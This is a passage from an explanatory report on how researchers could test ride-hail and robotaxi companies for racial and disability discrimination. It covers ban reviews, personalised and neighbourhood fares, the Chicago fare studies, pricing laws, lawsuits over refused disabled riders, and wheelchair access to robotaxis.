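The cleanest way to isolate $s$ is to show reviewers the same conduct by different people. Actors of different apparent race perform identical scenes in a parked car, such as spilling a drink, vaping or falling asleep. Each reviewer sees only one version of each scene, mixed in with their ordinary work, and decides how to respond. Detecting a difference between ban rates of 60 and 50 per cent takes 388 decisions per group. Twenty reviewers could provide enough decisions for both groups by judging about 40 clips each.

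Adding a third version, in which software blurs the rider's face and skin, would also test a remedy. If blurring removes the racial gap, the company could blur footage routinely, except when reviewers need to see a suspected minor to check their age. The same clips can also test any software that selects footage for review, which would help explain differences in $d$.

This experiment needs the company's cooperation or a regulator's order. A researcher without either could hire people to apply the published rules to the clips. That would show which rules leave the most room for bias, though not how the company's own staff behave.

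With access to company records, a researcher could compare the penalties that riders of different races receive for the same offence. Waymo's fee schedule should charge everyone $100 for a first unreported mess, so any racial difference in what riders pay for one needs an explanation. Bias could more easily affect charges for repeat violations and damage, where staff set the amount. But staff also decide what counts as an offence. If they record a few crumbs as a violation for Black riders but only a serious mess for white riders, then equal penalties for "the same offence" are harsher on Black riders. To account for this, a researcher should have someone who doesn't know the rider's race rate the severity of each mess from photographs of the empty car.

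If reviewers reverse many more bans on appeal for one group, the original decisions against that group may have rested on weaker grounds. But reversal rates also depend on who appeals. Suppose the company bans 100 people from each group, and 20 in each group are innocent. All the innocent people appeal and win. In group A all 80 guilty people also appeal, while in group B only 30 do. The reversal rate is 20 per cent for group A (20 of 100) and 40 per cent for group B (20 of 50), although the company made the same number of mistakes about both.

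The solution is to have a new reviewer re-examine a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed, without seeing the rider's name or the first decision. The audit should also count refusals that cannot be appealed. Before Waymo created its review process, Mohamed's refusal would not have appeared in any reversal rate, and the company could have concluded that its screening made no errors.

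### Ratings and complaints on ride-hail apps

On ride-hail apps, drivers are a major source of the evidence against passengers. The plans that Uber and Lyft gave California's regulator in 2016 concerned only unaccompanied minors, but they show how complaints can lead to account closures. When Uber received information suggesting that an account holder was a minor, it closed the account until the person produced photo identification. It permanently banned people after repeated reports that they were booking rides for minors. After a first such complaint, a Lyft employee contacted the user, and after several, Lyft closed the account.

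Requiring several complaints before closing an account protects riders from one hostile driver, but it can magnify a bias that many drivers share. Suppose white riders receive unfair complaints on 1 per cent of rides and Black riders on 3 per cent, and the company closes an account after three complaints. After 100 rides, about 8 per cent of white riders and 58 per cent of Black riders would lose their accounts, so a threefold difference in complaints would become a sevenfold difference in closures. Real rates are probably much lower, and companies may discount old complaints, but the same effect occurs whenever a company counts complaints without checking whether they are fair.

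Star ratings can do similar damage less visibly. Black and white testers in Seattle and Boston got similar ratings, but they took too few trips to show how small differences might build up over years.

A robotaxi has no driver to rate riders or file complaints, so this source of bias should disappear on an app that carries only robotaxis. Instead, a small staff reviews camera footage under one set of rules. The staff and the rules determine whether this is fairer, but it is easier to test than driver bias because a researcher can show 20 reviewers the same clip, which is not possible with thousands of drivers and a live ride.

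Waymo's privacy policy lists ratings among the information that a partner app may share with the company. These may be only the ratings that riders give their trips. If they include ratings that drivers give riders, drivers' bias could affect how robotaxi services treat passengers, as described earlier for apps that offer both human drivers and robotaxis.

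## Testing whether fares differ by person or by neighbourhood

A company can charge unequal fares in two ways. It may quote two people different prices for the same trip at the same moment, or it may quote everyone the same price for a given trip but charge more for trips that start or end in certain neighbourhoods. A company can do either without the other, so researchers need to test for each separately. They can compare people by collecting paired quotes, and compare neighbourhoods by analysing fares for many trips, adjusted for length.

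### Two phones, one trip

For a paired quote, the researcher puts two phones side by side, one with an account in a Black-sounding name and the other with an account in a white-sounding name. The researcher enters the same pickup point and destination on both, tosses a coin to decide which phone goes first, and requests the two prices within a second or two of each other. As with wait quotes, nobody has to book a ride.

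Identical accounts sometimes get different prices. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* cites Uber's written explanation that a slight difference in how long the app takes to load can change a price, and that GPS error can make adjacent phones seem up to 32 feet apart. The researcher therefore runs a control pair at the same time, two accounts with the same kind of name, to measure how much prices differ for reasons other than the name.

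Suppose the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of $1.50, and the researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gap of $0.50. The number of pairs needed is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\times 1.50^2}{0.50^2}\approx 70.7$$

or 71 pairs. A standard deviation of $1.50 is realistic for fares before discounts. When 37 of Consumer Reports' volunteers priced the same five-mile Lyft trip in Atlanta within the same minute, the starting fares fell mainly into two groups, at about $12.93 and $14.99. If each account had an even chance of landing in either group, the difference between two accounts would have a standard deviation of $1.46.

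Discounts add far more noise. Final prices on that trip ranged from $2.28 to $14.99, and with a standard deviation of $5, the same test would need 786 pairs. Recording the starting fare and the final price separately is better, since a gap might exist in only one of them.

The 71 pairs of quotes should not all come from the same two accounts. If one account has been placed in a high-priced group for an unrelated reason, every quote on it will be high. Suppose each pair of accounts supplies seven pairs of quotes, and lasting differences between accounts make up 30 per cent of the variation. By the earlier formula for repeated requests, the researcher then needs 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.8 times as many pairs of quotes, or about 200 from 29 pairs of accounts.

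The right figure to report is the average signed difference, which is the Black-named price minus the white-named price. The average absolute difference would be about $1.20 here even if names had no effect.

### What the 2026 price tests found

In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check prices on 30 routes in 17 states, half on Uber and half on Lyft, generally within six minutes of one another. Every route had at least two groups of prices 5 per cent or more apart. The median difference between the lowest and highest groups was 42.4 per cent.

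Consumer Reports first published a figure of 49.8 per cent. It corrected its results after Uber matched the anonymised data to its own records and found three mistakes, including a volunteer who had priced advance bookings instead of ordinary rides. The corrected figure still overstates the difference between two typical riders, because it compares the highest and lowest fares, and the gap between those tends to widen as more people join the test.

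Both companies denied using personal data to set base fares. They said they personalise only promotions and that the other differences came from real market conditions. Lyft added that dozens of people pricing one route at once could have raised the apparent demand. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who has audited both companies' prices, doubted that a few dozen people could do so outside the busiest places. A paired test with four phones largely avoids this problem.

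Timing explains some of the variation but probably not all of it. Eighteen volunteers priced an Uber trip in Phoenix at 5:47 p.m. and saw starting fares of roughly $55, $57, $58 and $60. After discounts, they would have paid between $41.21 and $56.96. Most of the spread therefore came from promotions, the only part of the price that both companies admit to personalising.

The Consumer Reports test shows that riders' prices differ enough for a sizeable racial gap to go unnoticed by anyone who sees only their own price. It does not show that such a gap exists, because Consumer Reports published no comparison by race and its volunteers were not representative of the population.

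### What differs between two accounts

Besides the name, a difference in price between two accounts could come from any of the following:

| Feature of the account | How it could change the price | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions | New riders and lapsed riders may get discounts | Record the fare before and after them |
| Trip history | Past trips may suggest how much a rider needs the service | Give both accounts the same trips first |
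| Membership | Subscribers may pay less | Use none, or the same one |
| Device and battery | Software may read them as signs of wealth or urgency | Use identical phones and swap them halfway |
| Payment method | A prepaid card may suggest a low income | Use the same kind of card |
| Exact location | Prices can change from one block to the next | Type in addresses instead of relying on GPS |

Some claims about which personal details affect fares are only suspicions. The evidence on phone batteries is a whistleblower's claim that one large ride-hail company charged more when a rider's battery was low. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the New York City Council cited this claim. Under its privacy policy, Lyft may infer a rider's gender from their first name, so a name can at least enter the company's data. Uber said it does not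 use race, gender, ethnicity or disability to set base prices or promotions.

Holding trip history constant can also hide a racial gap, because the gap may arise through that history. Both companies send discounts to win back people who have stopped riding. Suppose a trip costs $15. Riders who own cars use the app only occasionally and get 20 per cent off on four quotes in ten, while riders without cars use it every week and get the discount on one quote in ten. Car owners then pay $13.80 on average and riders without cars pay $14.70. If a larger share of Black riders than white riders lack cars, Black riders will pay more on average even though the software ignores race.

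New accounts can't show whether fares depend on a rider's account history. A second test should therefore recruit Black and white riders with established accounts and have them price the same list of trips at the same time. This would measure any gap in what the two groups would pay for the same trip, though a gap would not prove disparate treatment, since the riders differ in many ways. The volunteers can then share their trip counts, memberships and recent offers, so the researcher can see which of these are associated with higher fares.

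Personalised prices need not hurt poorer riders. Consumer Reports cites a 2017 study by two University of Chicago professors, which found that personalisation could have raised a company's profits by 55 per cent while lowering prices for more than 60 per cent of its customers. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes research on ride-hail platforms which found that market power, more than personal data, caused most of the loss to riders and drivers. But these results are about whole markets, and a policy that lowers most people's fares can still raise them for one group.

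### Laws on personalised prices

Of the pricing laws in force in early December 2026, New York State's most clearly covers ride-hail. Since 10 November 2025, most businesses that use a customer's personal data to set a price have had to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). A company that ignores a warning from the attorney general can face a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

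The statute exempts location data that a ride-hail service uses "solely to calculate the fare based on mileage and trip duration" (New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025)). A fare based only on time and distance therefore needs no label, but a fare that also depends on demand near the rider may need one. TechSpot reported that Uber displays the label in New York but says it considers only geography and real-time demand. The label doesn't show which data the company used or how much they changed the price, so it does little to help measure a gap in fares.

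Most of the newer laws ban certain personalised prices outright, but they were written mainly for shops. New Jersey's law covers groceries (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026), as does Seattle's (Consumer Reports, *Seattle City Council votes to ban surveillance pricing in sale of groceries*). Chain Store Age reported that Maryland's was due to take effect on 1 October 2026.

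According to ICSC, Connecticut's ban on personal pricing applies to retailers and delivery services from July 2027 and does not cover prices based on location or supply and demand. The pricing rules in a separate Connecticut privacy law take effect earlier, on 1 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026). Under that law, other businesses that show prices online may have to disclose when they used personal data to raise them (Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA*, 2026).

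New York City may go further. On 12 November 2026 its council voted 44 to 5 for a ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The bill as introduced covered any business selling goods or services in the city, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*. Smalley reports that the bill allows "bona fide discounts", which matters for ride-hail because Uber and Lyft say they personalise discounts. A company could keep one base fare and charge people different amounts by choosing who gets money off. A broader state bill was awaiting the governor's signature in mid-November. In October the Federal Trade Commission ordered Uber and eight other companies to explain how they use personal data in pricing, which may produce more evidence.

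### Fares by neighbourhood in Chicago

Chicago makes ride-hail companies publish their fares, so researchers can test for neighbourhood differences without opening any accounts. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy’s Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2020) draws on about 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019, or about 68 million after excluding shared rides and incomplete records. The city rounds fares to the nearest $2.50. It publishes nothing about the riders, so the study uses census data on the tracts where trips began and ended.

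They averaged the fare per mile in each of 1,159 tracts. For each demographic trait, they then split the tracts at a threshold $t$, such as 20 per cent non-white, and calculated the standardised difference between the two sides:

$$d_t=\frac{\bar Y_{\text{below }t}-\bar Y_{\text{above }t}}{\sigma_Y}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the mean fare per mile and $\sigma_Y$ is its standard deviation. They repeated this at every threshold and averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. A negative result means that fares are higher where the trait is common.

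| Residents' trait | Ride-hail fare per mile, by pickup | Ride-hail fare per mile, by drop-off | Ride-hail seconds per mile, by drop-off | Taxi fare per mile, by drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.31 | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Below the poverty line | −0.19 | −0.28 | −0.25 | 0.05 (n.s.) |
| Over 40 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| High school education or less | 0.24 | 0.15 (n.s.) | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.41 |

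(The results marked n.s. are not statistically significant.)

Ride-hail trips cost more per mile in tracts with more non-white or poor residents, but taxi trips did not. By the usual convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so the racial effect is fairly small, and the effect of age is about twice as large. These effects are measured in standard deviations. If the standard deviation of fares per mile across tracts were 50 cents, an effect of 0.32 would be 16 cents a mile.

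The combined figure also doesn't show which tracts account for the difference. Tracts less than 5 per cent non-white had fares about 1.1 standard deviations below the rest, but splitting the city at 60 per cent non-white gave a difference of only about 0.15. Much of the effect seems to come from unusually low fares in the whitest tracts, and less from high fares in mostly non-white ones. The statistical tests may also overstate the significance of the difference, because they shuffle tracts as if each were independent, although neighbouring tracts tend to have similar residents and fares.

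### Trip length and travel time

Fares per mile are hard to compare when trips differ in length. Suppose every ride costs $3 plus $1.50 a mile. A two-mile trip costs $6, or $3 a mile, and a ten-mile trip costs $18, or $1.80 a mile. A neighbourhood where people take short rides to the station would look overcharged even though everyone pays the same rates.

The bias in the Chicago data could make the fare gap look larger or smaller than it is. Pandey and Caliskan suggest that residents of non-white neighbourhoods may travel further to reach restaurants and bars. If so, the fixed part of the fare would make their trips look cheaper per mile and hide some of the gap.

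Travel time is the more convincing explanation. Ride-hail fares depend on minutes as well as miles, and for drop-offs the effects on seconds per mile nearly match the effects on fares in all four rows of the table. Slower trips could therefore account for most of the racial difference. Pandey and Caliskan accept that trip duration may explain it, but they did not run a regression to show how much of the difference remained after controlling for duration. The contrast with taxis is weaker than it looks because the taxi data covered only 820 tracts.

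A regression on individual trips would deal with both problems:

$$\text{fare}_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{miles}_i+\beta_2\,\text{minutes}_i+\gamma B_i+\text{hour effects}+\varepsilon_i$$

$B_i$ is the Black share of residents in the tract where the trip starts, so $\gamma$ is how many dollars more a trip of the same length at the same hour costs if it starts in an all-Black tract rather than one with no Black residents. The city's rounding can change a single fare by as much as $1.25, but it changes an average of thousands of fares very little.

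### Local supply and demand

Busy neighbourhoods in Chicago had much higher fares, as expected when the apps raise prices during shortages. Non-white tracts had fewer trips but higher fares, which Pandey and Caliskan call an anomaly. They suggest that drivers avoided these tracts, so even modest demand exceeded supply. An anonymous driver told them that bonuses for working elsewhere also drew drivers away from low-income districts.

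If drivers caused a shortage by avoiding Black neighbourhoods, the fare software turned their avoidance into higher prices. Adjusting for the supply of drivers would then hide that effect, just as adjusting for past demand can hide a similar effect in service areas. However, surge prices depend mainly on conditions at the pickup point, and the racial effect was larger for drop-offs. This counts against the theory and suggests slow journeys as a better explanation, though the two estimates may differ by chance. An app might also charge more for destinations from which drivers return empty.

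A robotaxi company controls both the price and where its empty cars wait. If it keeps few cars in a district and then charges more because cars are scarce there, the shortage is a poor justification for the fare. As with coverage ratios, the researcher should report the unadjusted fare gap first.

### From neighbourhoods to riders

Lyft called the Chicago study "deeply flawed" because it relied on neighbourhood demographics. Pandey and Caliskan say they compared neighbourhoods and could not know who was riding, so the criticism applies to people who cite the study as proof that Black riders pay more.

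Suppose trips from the Southside, where 80 per cent of residents are Black, cost $1 more than the same trips from the Northside, where 20 per cent are Black. If the two districts have equal numbers of trips and riders resemble residents, Black riders pay 80 cents extra on average and white riders 20 cents, a gap of 60 cents. If half the riders in each district are Black, both groups pay the same on average. If most people riding from the Southside are white visitors leaving a stadium, white riders pay more.

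The study adds to the confusion by calling its result disparate impact, although the city's data cannot show whether the higher fares are justified.

### Later Chicago data

In *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used 81 million Chicago ride-hail trips from 2023 and early 2024 to study whether ride-hail costs more than taxis, rather than whether fares differ by person or neighbourhood. They trained a model to predict ride-hail fares from distance, duration, time and location, then used it to price 5.8 million actual taxi trips. The predicted ride-hail fare was clearly below the taxi fare in about 15 per cent of these trips and clearly above it in just under 1 per cent. Their formal test is hard to interpret because they state its null hypothesis in two opposite ways. The comparison also leaves out taxes, tolls and service fees.

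Liu and colleagues did not compare neighbourhoods by race, so their results neither support nor contradict Pandey and Caliskan's. Their method could be adapted to find neighbourhood surcharges. Their model uses pickup and drop-off locations as inputs, so its predicted fares would include any such surcharge. A researcher would have to leave location out and check which neighbourhoods' fares exceed the predictions.

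*Chicago Ridehail Charts* (2026) takes this approach. The site fits a base fare, a rate per mile and a rate per minute to trips on the first Thursday of each month, then plots how far fares from each of the city's 77 community areas differ from that formula. It singles out O'Hare airport, the downtown Loop and the Near North Side as high-priced. All three have heavy demand, and none is a poor Black district. This weakens the case that Black neighbourhoods as such face a surcharge, although South Side residents who ride home from downtown also pay the downtown premium. The charts do not use data on race, and no one appears to have published the regression set out above for recent years.

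Fare records, like the Lyft trip records from Los Angeles, leave out people who gave up, in this case after seeing the price. Suppose half the quotes in two districts are $10 and half are $16. Everyone in the richer district accepts, so the average fare there is $13. In the poorer district, half the people quoted $16 refuse, so the average fare is $12. From these records, the poorer district would seem to get a better deal, even though it gets the same quotes and fewer rides.

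Fare quotes avoid this and also work for robotaxis. The researcher picks trips of similar length and expected duration from Black and white districts, and gets a quote for each from a robotaxi app and a ride-hail app in the same minute. Quoting every trip in both directions helps, because the distance is nearly the same each way. If the outward trip from a Black district costs more than the return at most hours, something about the pickup point is raising the price.

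### What average fares leave out

The average American Uber or Lyft fare rose 9.6 per cent in 2025, to $23.66 in December, according to figures from the driver-data company Gridwise in Entrepreneur's *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (2026). In Austin and Atlanta, Uber charges the same for a Waymo as for a car with a driver, so a Waymo passenger saves only the tip. A 15 per cent tip on the average fare is $3.55.

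Neither comparison measures gaps between groups. An average mixes short trips with long ones and cheap cities with expensive ones. If Black riders paid $21 on average and white riders $25, Black riders might only have taken shorter trips, and they could still be paying more for trips of the same length. And if a robotaxi costs the same as a ride-hail trip with a human driver, its fare includes any neighbourhood surcharge in the ride-hail fare.

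What people pay depends partly on whether they compare prices. According to ThePrint's *Americans losing money on cabs* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research paper found that Uber's and Lyft's prices for the same trip differ by about 14 per cent, or $3.50, and that riders rarely check both. Someone whose district has only one robotaxi service cannot compare robotaxi fares, so differences in coverage between districts can lead to differences in what people pay.

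### Fixed quotes and detours

Until about 2016, Uber and Lyft charged by the mile and the minute, so a driver could earn more by taking a longer route, and some women in the Boston experiment suspected their drivers of doing this. At $1 a mile and 25 cents a minute, a detour of one mile and four minutes adds $2 to the fare. When the fare is fixed before the trip, a detour takes more of the passenger's time but doesn't raise the fare. A robotaxi has no driver who could earn more from a detour.

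A fixed quote does not prevent fares from differing by neighbourhood. If the software adds $2 to every trip from the Southside, each rider pays it upfront, and the map shows no unusual route to complain about. The quote also depends on predicted distance and time, so trips from the outer suburbs may cost more in a robotaxi that cannot use the freeway if the company bases the fare on the slower route.

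It is harder to test whether overcharging has moved from detours to neighbourhoods, because that requires neighbourhood fares from before the companies switched to fixed quotes. Chicago's records begin in late 2018, about two years too late. Robotaxis offer a better opportunity, because a researcher can collect ride-hail quotes in a city before robotaxis arrive, then collect quotes from both services afterwards, and see whether the neighbourhood gap was already there.

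## Testing service to disabled riders

Removing the driver helps some disabled riders much more than others. A driverless car has no driver to refuse a guide dog, but someone who has to stay in a powered wheelchair can't board one unless the manufacturer built it for wheelchairs. A single average for disabled riders would hide this difference, so researchers have to test each group separately.

### Wheelchair users on a Hungarian carpooling site

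Some of the best evidence on how drivers treat disabled passengers comes from carpooling, in which private drivers offer spare seats on trips they are already making. For *Disabled and Romani passengers face similar levels of discrimination*, Simonovits, Kurdi and Simonovits (2023) sent 1,005 requests from invented passengers to drivers on a Hungarian platform in the autumn of 2021. About a third of the requests mentioned a wheelchair that would go in the boot and said the passenger needed no help. Another third came from passengers whose names and faces suggested they were Roma. The control passengers said they were bringing a large item about the size of a wheelchair, so lost boot space should not explain a difference in how drivers responded.

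Drivers approved 70 per cent of requests from control passengers, 56 per cent from disabled passengers and 52 per cent from Roma passengers. The gap for disabled passengers is 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 7 to 21 points. At these rates, a control passenger needs 1.4 requests on average to get a ride and a wheelchair user needs 1.8.

Drivers refused wheelchair users more often than control passengers, but they were friendly to them and wrote them longer messages (130 characters against 93). In a separate survey, 398 Hungarian car owners rated their willingness to share a ride with a disabled person at 75 out of 100, compared with 50 for a Roma person. Asking drivers about their attitudes would therefore have been a poor substitute for the experiment.

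Half the profiles had a good star rating and mostly favourable reviews, which did not measurably reduce the gap. Simonovits and colleagues take this as evidence against statistical discrimination, but the experiment was too small to settle the question. By a rough calculation, even a 14-point change in the gap would have had only about a 50% chance of being statistically significant. The reviews also contained comments like "good company", which would not reassure a driver who doubted that the passenger could manage without help.

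### The federal suits against Uber and Lyft

American ride-hail drivers have less freedom to choose their riders. According to the Justice Department (2026), the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) requires Lyft to carry disabled people with their service animals and to help riders who use folding wheelchairs. The department sued Lyft on 9 November 2026, alleging that the company and its drivers routinely refuse disabled riders, charge some of them cancellation fees after refusing them, and deny the front seat to people who need it. It is seeking $53 million for riders who complained, a civil penalty, and an order changing Lyft's policies and training.

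One of those riders, James Rath, said a driver at an airport refused his guide dog and drove off without cancelling the trip, according to ABC News' *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities* (2026). Lyft disputes the allegations and says drivers who break its rules on service animals and folding wheelchairs can permanently lose their accounts. MPR News reported in March 2026 that Lyft would pay $63,000 to Tori Andres, a blind student, after Minnesota investigators found that drivers had cancelled several of her rides. Lyft also disputed that violation.

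The department had sued Uber on similar grounds on 11 September 2025, seeking $125 million. The judge denied Uber's motion to dismiss on 5 March 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2026). That ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether Uber broke the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026) explains that the judge thought the department had alleged that Uber had enough control over its drivers to be liable for what they do.

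Lawsuits show that refusals happen but not how often, and surveys have a similar problem. *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes an online survey from 2023 and 2024 in which 73 per cent of ride-hail users with guide dogs reported dropped trips, as did nearly half of those with canes or sighted guides. These are shares of riders rather than trips. If drivers dropped 5 per cent of trips at random, 74 per cent of riders would have had at least one dropped by their 26th request. Olivia Norman, who has a guide dog, told a hearing in Washington, DC, that drivers refuse her about half the time. The survey and her account could both be accurate, and only a count of requests and refusals would show whether her experience is typical.

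Rules against refusals have not worked well. In 2016, Uber settled a suit by the National Federation of the Blind. It agreed to remind drivers that they must accept service animals, and to drop drivers who knowingly refused them. When monitoring ended in 2020, a court found that Uber had reduced discriminatory incidents, "albeit only slightly", according to the Congressional Research Service.

### What blind riders report gaining

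Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind told the same hearing that her first driverless ride gave her "freedom". She told Kagan-Kans that her dog naps on the floor of a robotaxi. Blind people without dogs benefit too, because a blind person travelling alone in a robotaxi does not have to explain anything to a stranger.

The American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of blind and low-vision people consider developing autonomous vehicles important, compared with 41 per cent of sighted people. But only 49 per cent of blind people who had ridden in one found it fully accessible. Kagan-Kans puts that figure at 75 per cent for riders without disabilities. Blind riders had trouble finding the car, missed audible cues, and got out in unsafe or distant places. Blind people may want robotaxis more than sighted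 people do, even though they like the rides less, because their other options are much worse.

Counting refused trips also understates the harm drivers' refusals do. The foundation says some people expect not to replace their guide dog when it retires because drivers turn them away so often. Someone who gives up a dog for this reason will be refused less often, so the service will seem to have improved in the records.

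### Who carries a powered wheelchair

Waymo offers wheelchair-accessible vehicles in some cities, but its *Accessibility features* says they are "manually driven, not autonomous". The other companies don't offer automated ones either.

| Company | Service for riders who stay in their wheelchair | Who drives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Through the app in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and through support staff in Phoenix | People | Waymo |
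| Zoox | Its purpose-built car cannot take wheelchairs | No accessible car | Fitzgerald (2026), in *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* |
| Tesla | Says it is developing an accessible robotaxi | No accessible robotaxi yet | NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* |
| Uber and Lyft | In a limited number of places | People | Congressional Research Service |

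Waymo told Washington's council in July 2026 that it had not found an electric vehicle that was fully wheelchair-accessible and could also take its equipment, NOTUS reported. Electric cars are hard to make accessible because their batteries are usually in the floor, where they get in the way of a ramp. However, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) describes how Zoox designed its own car around four inward-facing seats. Although Zoox did not have to rely on another manufacturer's design, its car still excludes wheelchairs.

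A robotaxi service without accessible cars would mostly preserve the gap that exists in ride-hail, but its gap would be much larger than that of taxis. Ride-hail already serves these riders badly, and Kelly Mack, a wheelchair user in Washington, told NOTUS that most accessible Ubers and Lyfts cancel on her. Washington's taxi companies must make 20 per cent of their fleets accessible, and they complete about 96 per cent of the city's wheelchair-accessible rides, or more than 166,000 in 2025. If the 96 per cent figure also covers 2025, all other services completed about 7,000, or 19 a day.

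Robotaxis could also make the gap worse by taking ordinary passengers from taxi companies, which would then run fewer accessible cabs. Wheelchair users in Washington say this happened after Uber and Lyft arrived. Their account is plausible, but the taxi companies are also short of drivers, possibly for other reasons. A researcher could test for this effect by comparing the change in the number of accessible taxi rides after robotaxis arrive with the change in similar cities that have none.

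### The complaint about Waymo in Nevada

Nevada's transport regulator approved up to 1,000 Waymo cars for the Las Vegas area in August 2026. Days later Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate from New York, petitioned it to reconsider. She cannot ride without her powered wheelchair, which weighs 388 pounds and does not fold, according to Girnus (2026), in *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb*. Brickl argued that Waymo had broken state law by arranging no alternative for people like her. For a trip she was planning to Las Vegas, one company had quoted her $373 each way between the airport and her hotel. Another had quoted $254 but could not take a wheelchair over 300 pounds.

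The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026) requires a driverless car company to let passengers say that they need an accessible vehicle. If the company cannot supply one, it must direct them to another accessible provider or means of transport, "if available". This is weaker than the law Fitzgerald describes, which requires companies to provide accessible vehicles on request. Waymo had no contract with an accessible provider in Nevada when Fitzgerald wrote, but the law doesn't clearly require one, and giving Brickl the number of a suitable taxi firm might be enough to comply.

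Waymo replied that it would comply with the state's requirements and was assessing how to go beyond them in Las Vegas. The regulator told Girnus that only a court could hear a challenge from someone who had not been a party to the application. Fitzgerald disagrees, citing a state rule that allows petitions within 15 days. The regulator also said that companies must deal with accessibility before it issues a final permit.

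A tester can check Waymo's promise by asking for an accessible ride, giving the wheelchair's weight and following the referral to its end. The tester should record whether anyone comes, how long it takes and what it costs. Nevada bars a robotaxi company from charging a passenger more because of a disability, but that rule may not cover the firm that receives the referral.

### Why equal treatment is the wrong measure

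An ordinary Waymo would come for Brickl just as it would for anyone else, but she would be unable to get in. A paired test that counted refusals would find no gap, because the company treats both passengers identically. The ADA can require more than identical treatment. A transport company must also make "reasonable modifications" to its policies when disabled people need them to use the service, unless the changes would fundamentally alter it.

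The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which Uber applied the same fee to all riders who took more than a few minutes to reach the car, including those whose disabilities slowed them down. After the Justice Department sued in 2021, Uber agreed to waive the fee for riders who certify that they need more time, and more than 65,000 users shared several million dollars. The useful measure was how often disabled riders paid the fee because of their disability, since comparing fees for equal delays would have revealed no problem. The duty to accommodate can require a company to give some riders something that others don't get, whereas a finding of disparate impact might lead it to drop a rule for everyone.

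The ADA does not require any company to buy accessible cars. The Congressional Research Service found three cases over accessible vehicles that had gone to trial, and the ride-hail companies won all of them. The courts held that the plaintiffs' proposals would not have produced a meaningful service or justified their cost, and one court blamed the small number of drivers with accessible vehicles. That argument is weaker for a robotaxi company, which doesn't depend on drivers to supply its cars, though the company can still argue that no suitable vehicle exists.

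A test of accommodation must therefore measure both how well disabled riders can travel now and how much better they could travel at a reasonable cost. Courts have asked plaintiffs for "concrete" proposals, and a plaintiff could base one on Waymo's existing human-driven vans. If the vans in Phoenix usually arrived within 20 minutes at a modest cost per trip, Waymo would find it harder to argue that a similar service in Las Vegas was unreasonable.

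### Testing for guide dogs

If blind testers who can travel with either a dog or a cane use each on randomly chosen trips, many of the differences between testers disappear from the comparison. Comparing their cane trips with a sighted tester's trips gives a rougher estimate of the effect of blindness itself. If drivers refuse 20 per cent of trips with a dog and 5 per cent with a cane, the earlier formula gives a sample size of 76 trips of each kind, or more if a few testers make them all.

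The log must include drivers who see the dog and leave without cancelling. Both ride-hail companies now let riders identify themselves as service-animal users, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million*. Testers can turn this feature on for a random half of their trips. If drivers refuse just as often when it is on, but sooner, the feature saves blind riders time without reducing discrimination.

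The same testers will probably find almost no refusals in robotaxis, but they should also check for cleaning charges after each ride. If a company charges guide-dog users for ordinary dog hair, some of the burden will have moved from matching riders with cars to penalizing them afterwards.

### Testing accessible rides

To test service to wheelchair users, the researcher requests an ordinary car and a wheelchair-accessible one from the same place a few minutes apart, at all hours and throughout the service area. In Phoenix, the researcher should measure the wait from when the rider contacts Waymo's support staff. Wheelchair users should take and complete the accessible trips, because accessible vans are scarce and a cancelled test request could leave someone else waiting. The main outcomes are the share of requests completed and the ratio of the average waits for the two types of car.

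Both depend on counting every request. In 2022, California's regulator let ride-hail companies qualify for an exemption if 80 per cent of completed accessible trips met a response-time target. Streetsblog California's *The Controversy Over How to Regulate Wheelchair Service by Uber and Lyft* (2022) explains that disability advocates objected because the law referred to requested trips. Suppose riders make 100 requests, a company completes 50, and 42 of those cars arrive on time. The company scores 84 per cent if the regulator counts only completed trips, and 42 per cent if it counts all requests.

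The ratio of waits can mislead in the same way. Suppose ordinary cars always come, after an average of six minutes, but only 50 of 100 riders who request an accessible car get one, after an average of 18 minutes. The ratio for completed waits is 3. If the other 50 riders gave up after an hour, counting each of them as a 60-minute wait raises the average for accessible cars to 39 minutes and the ratio to 6.5.

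CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists the counts needed to avoid this for robotaxis: accessible rides requested, fulfilled, unfulfilled because no vehicle was available, and unfulfilled because the operator refused.

### Testing for the loss of a driver's help

Lyft requires its drivers to help stow folding wheelchairs unless they are physically unable to. A robotaxi has no driver, so a rider who can get into the seat but cannot lift the wheelchair into the boot has nobody to stow it.

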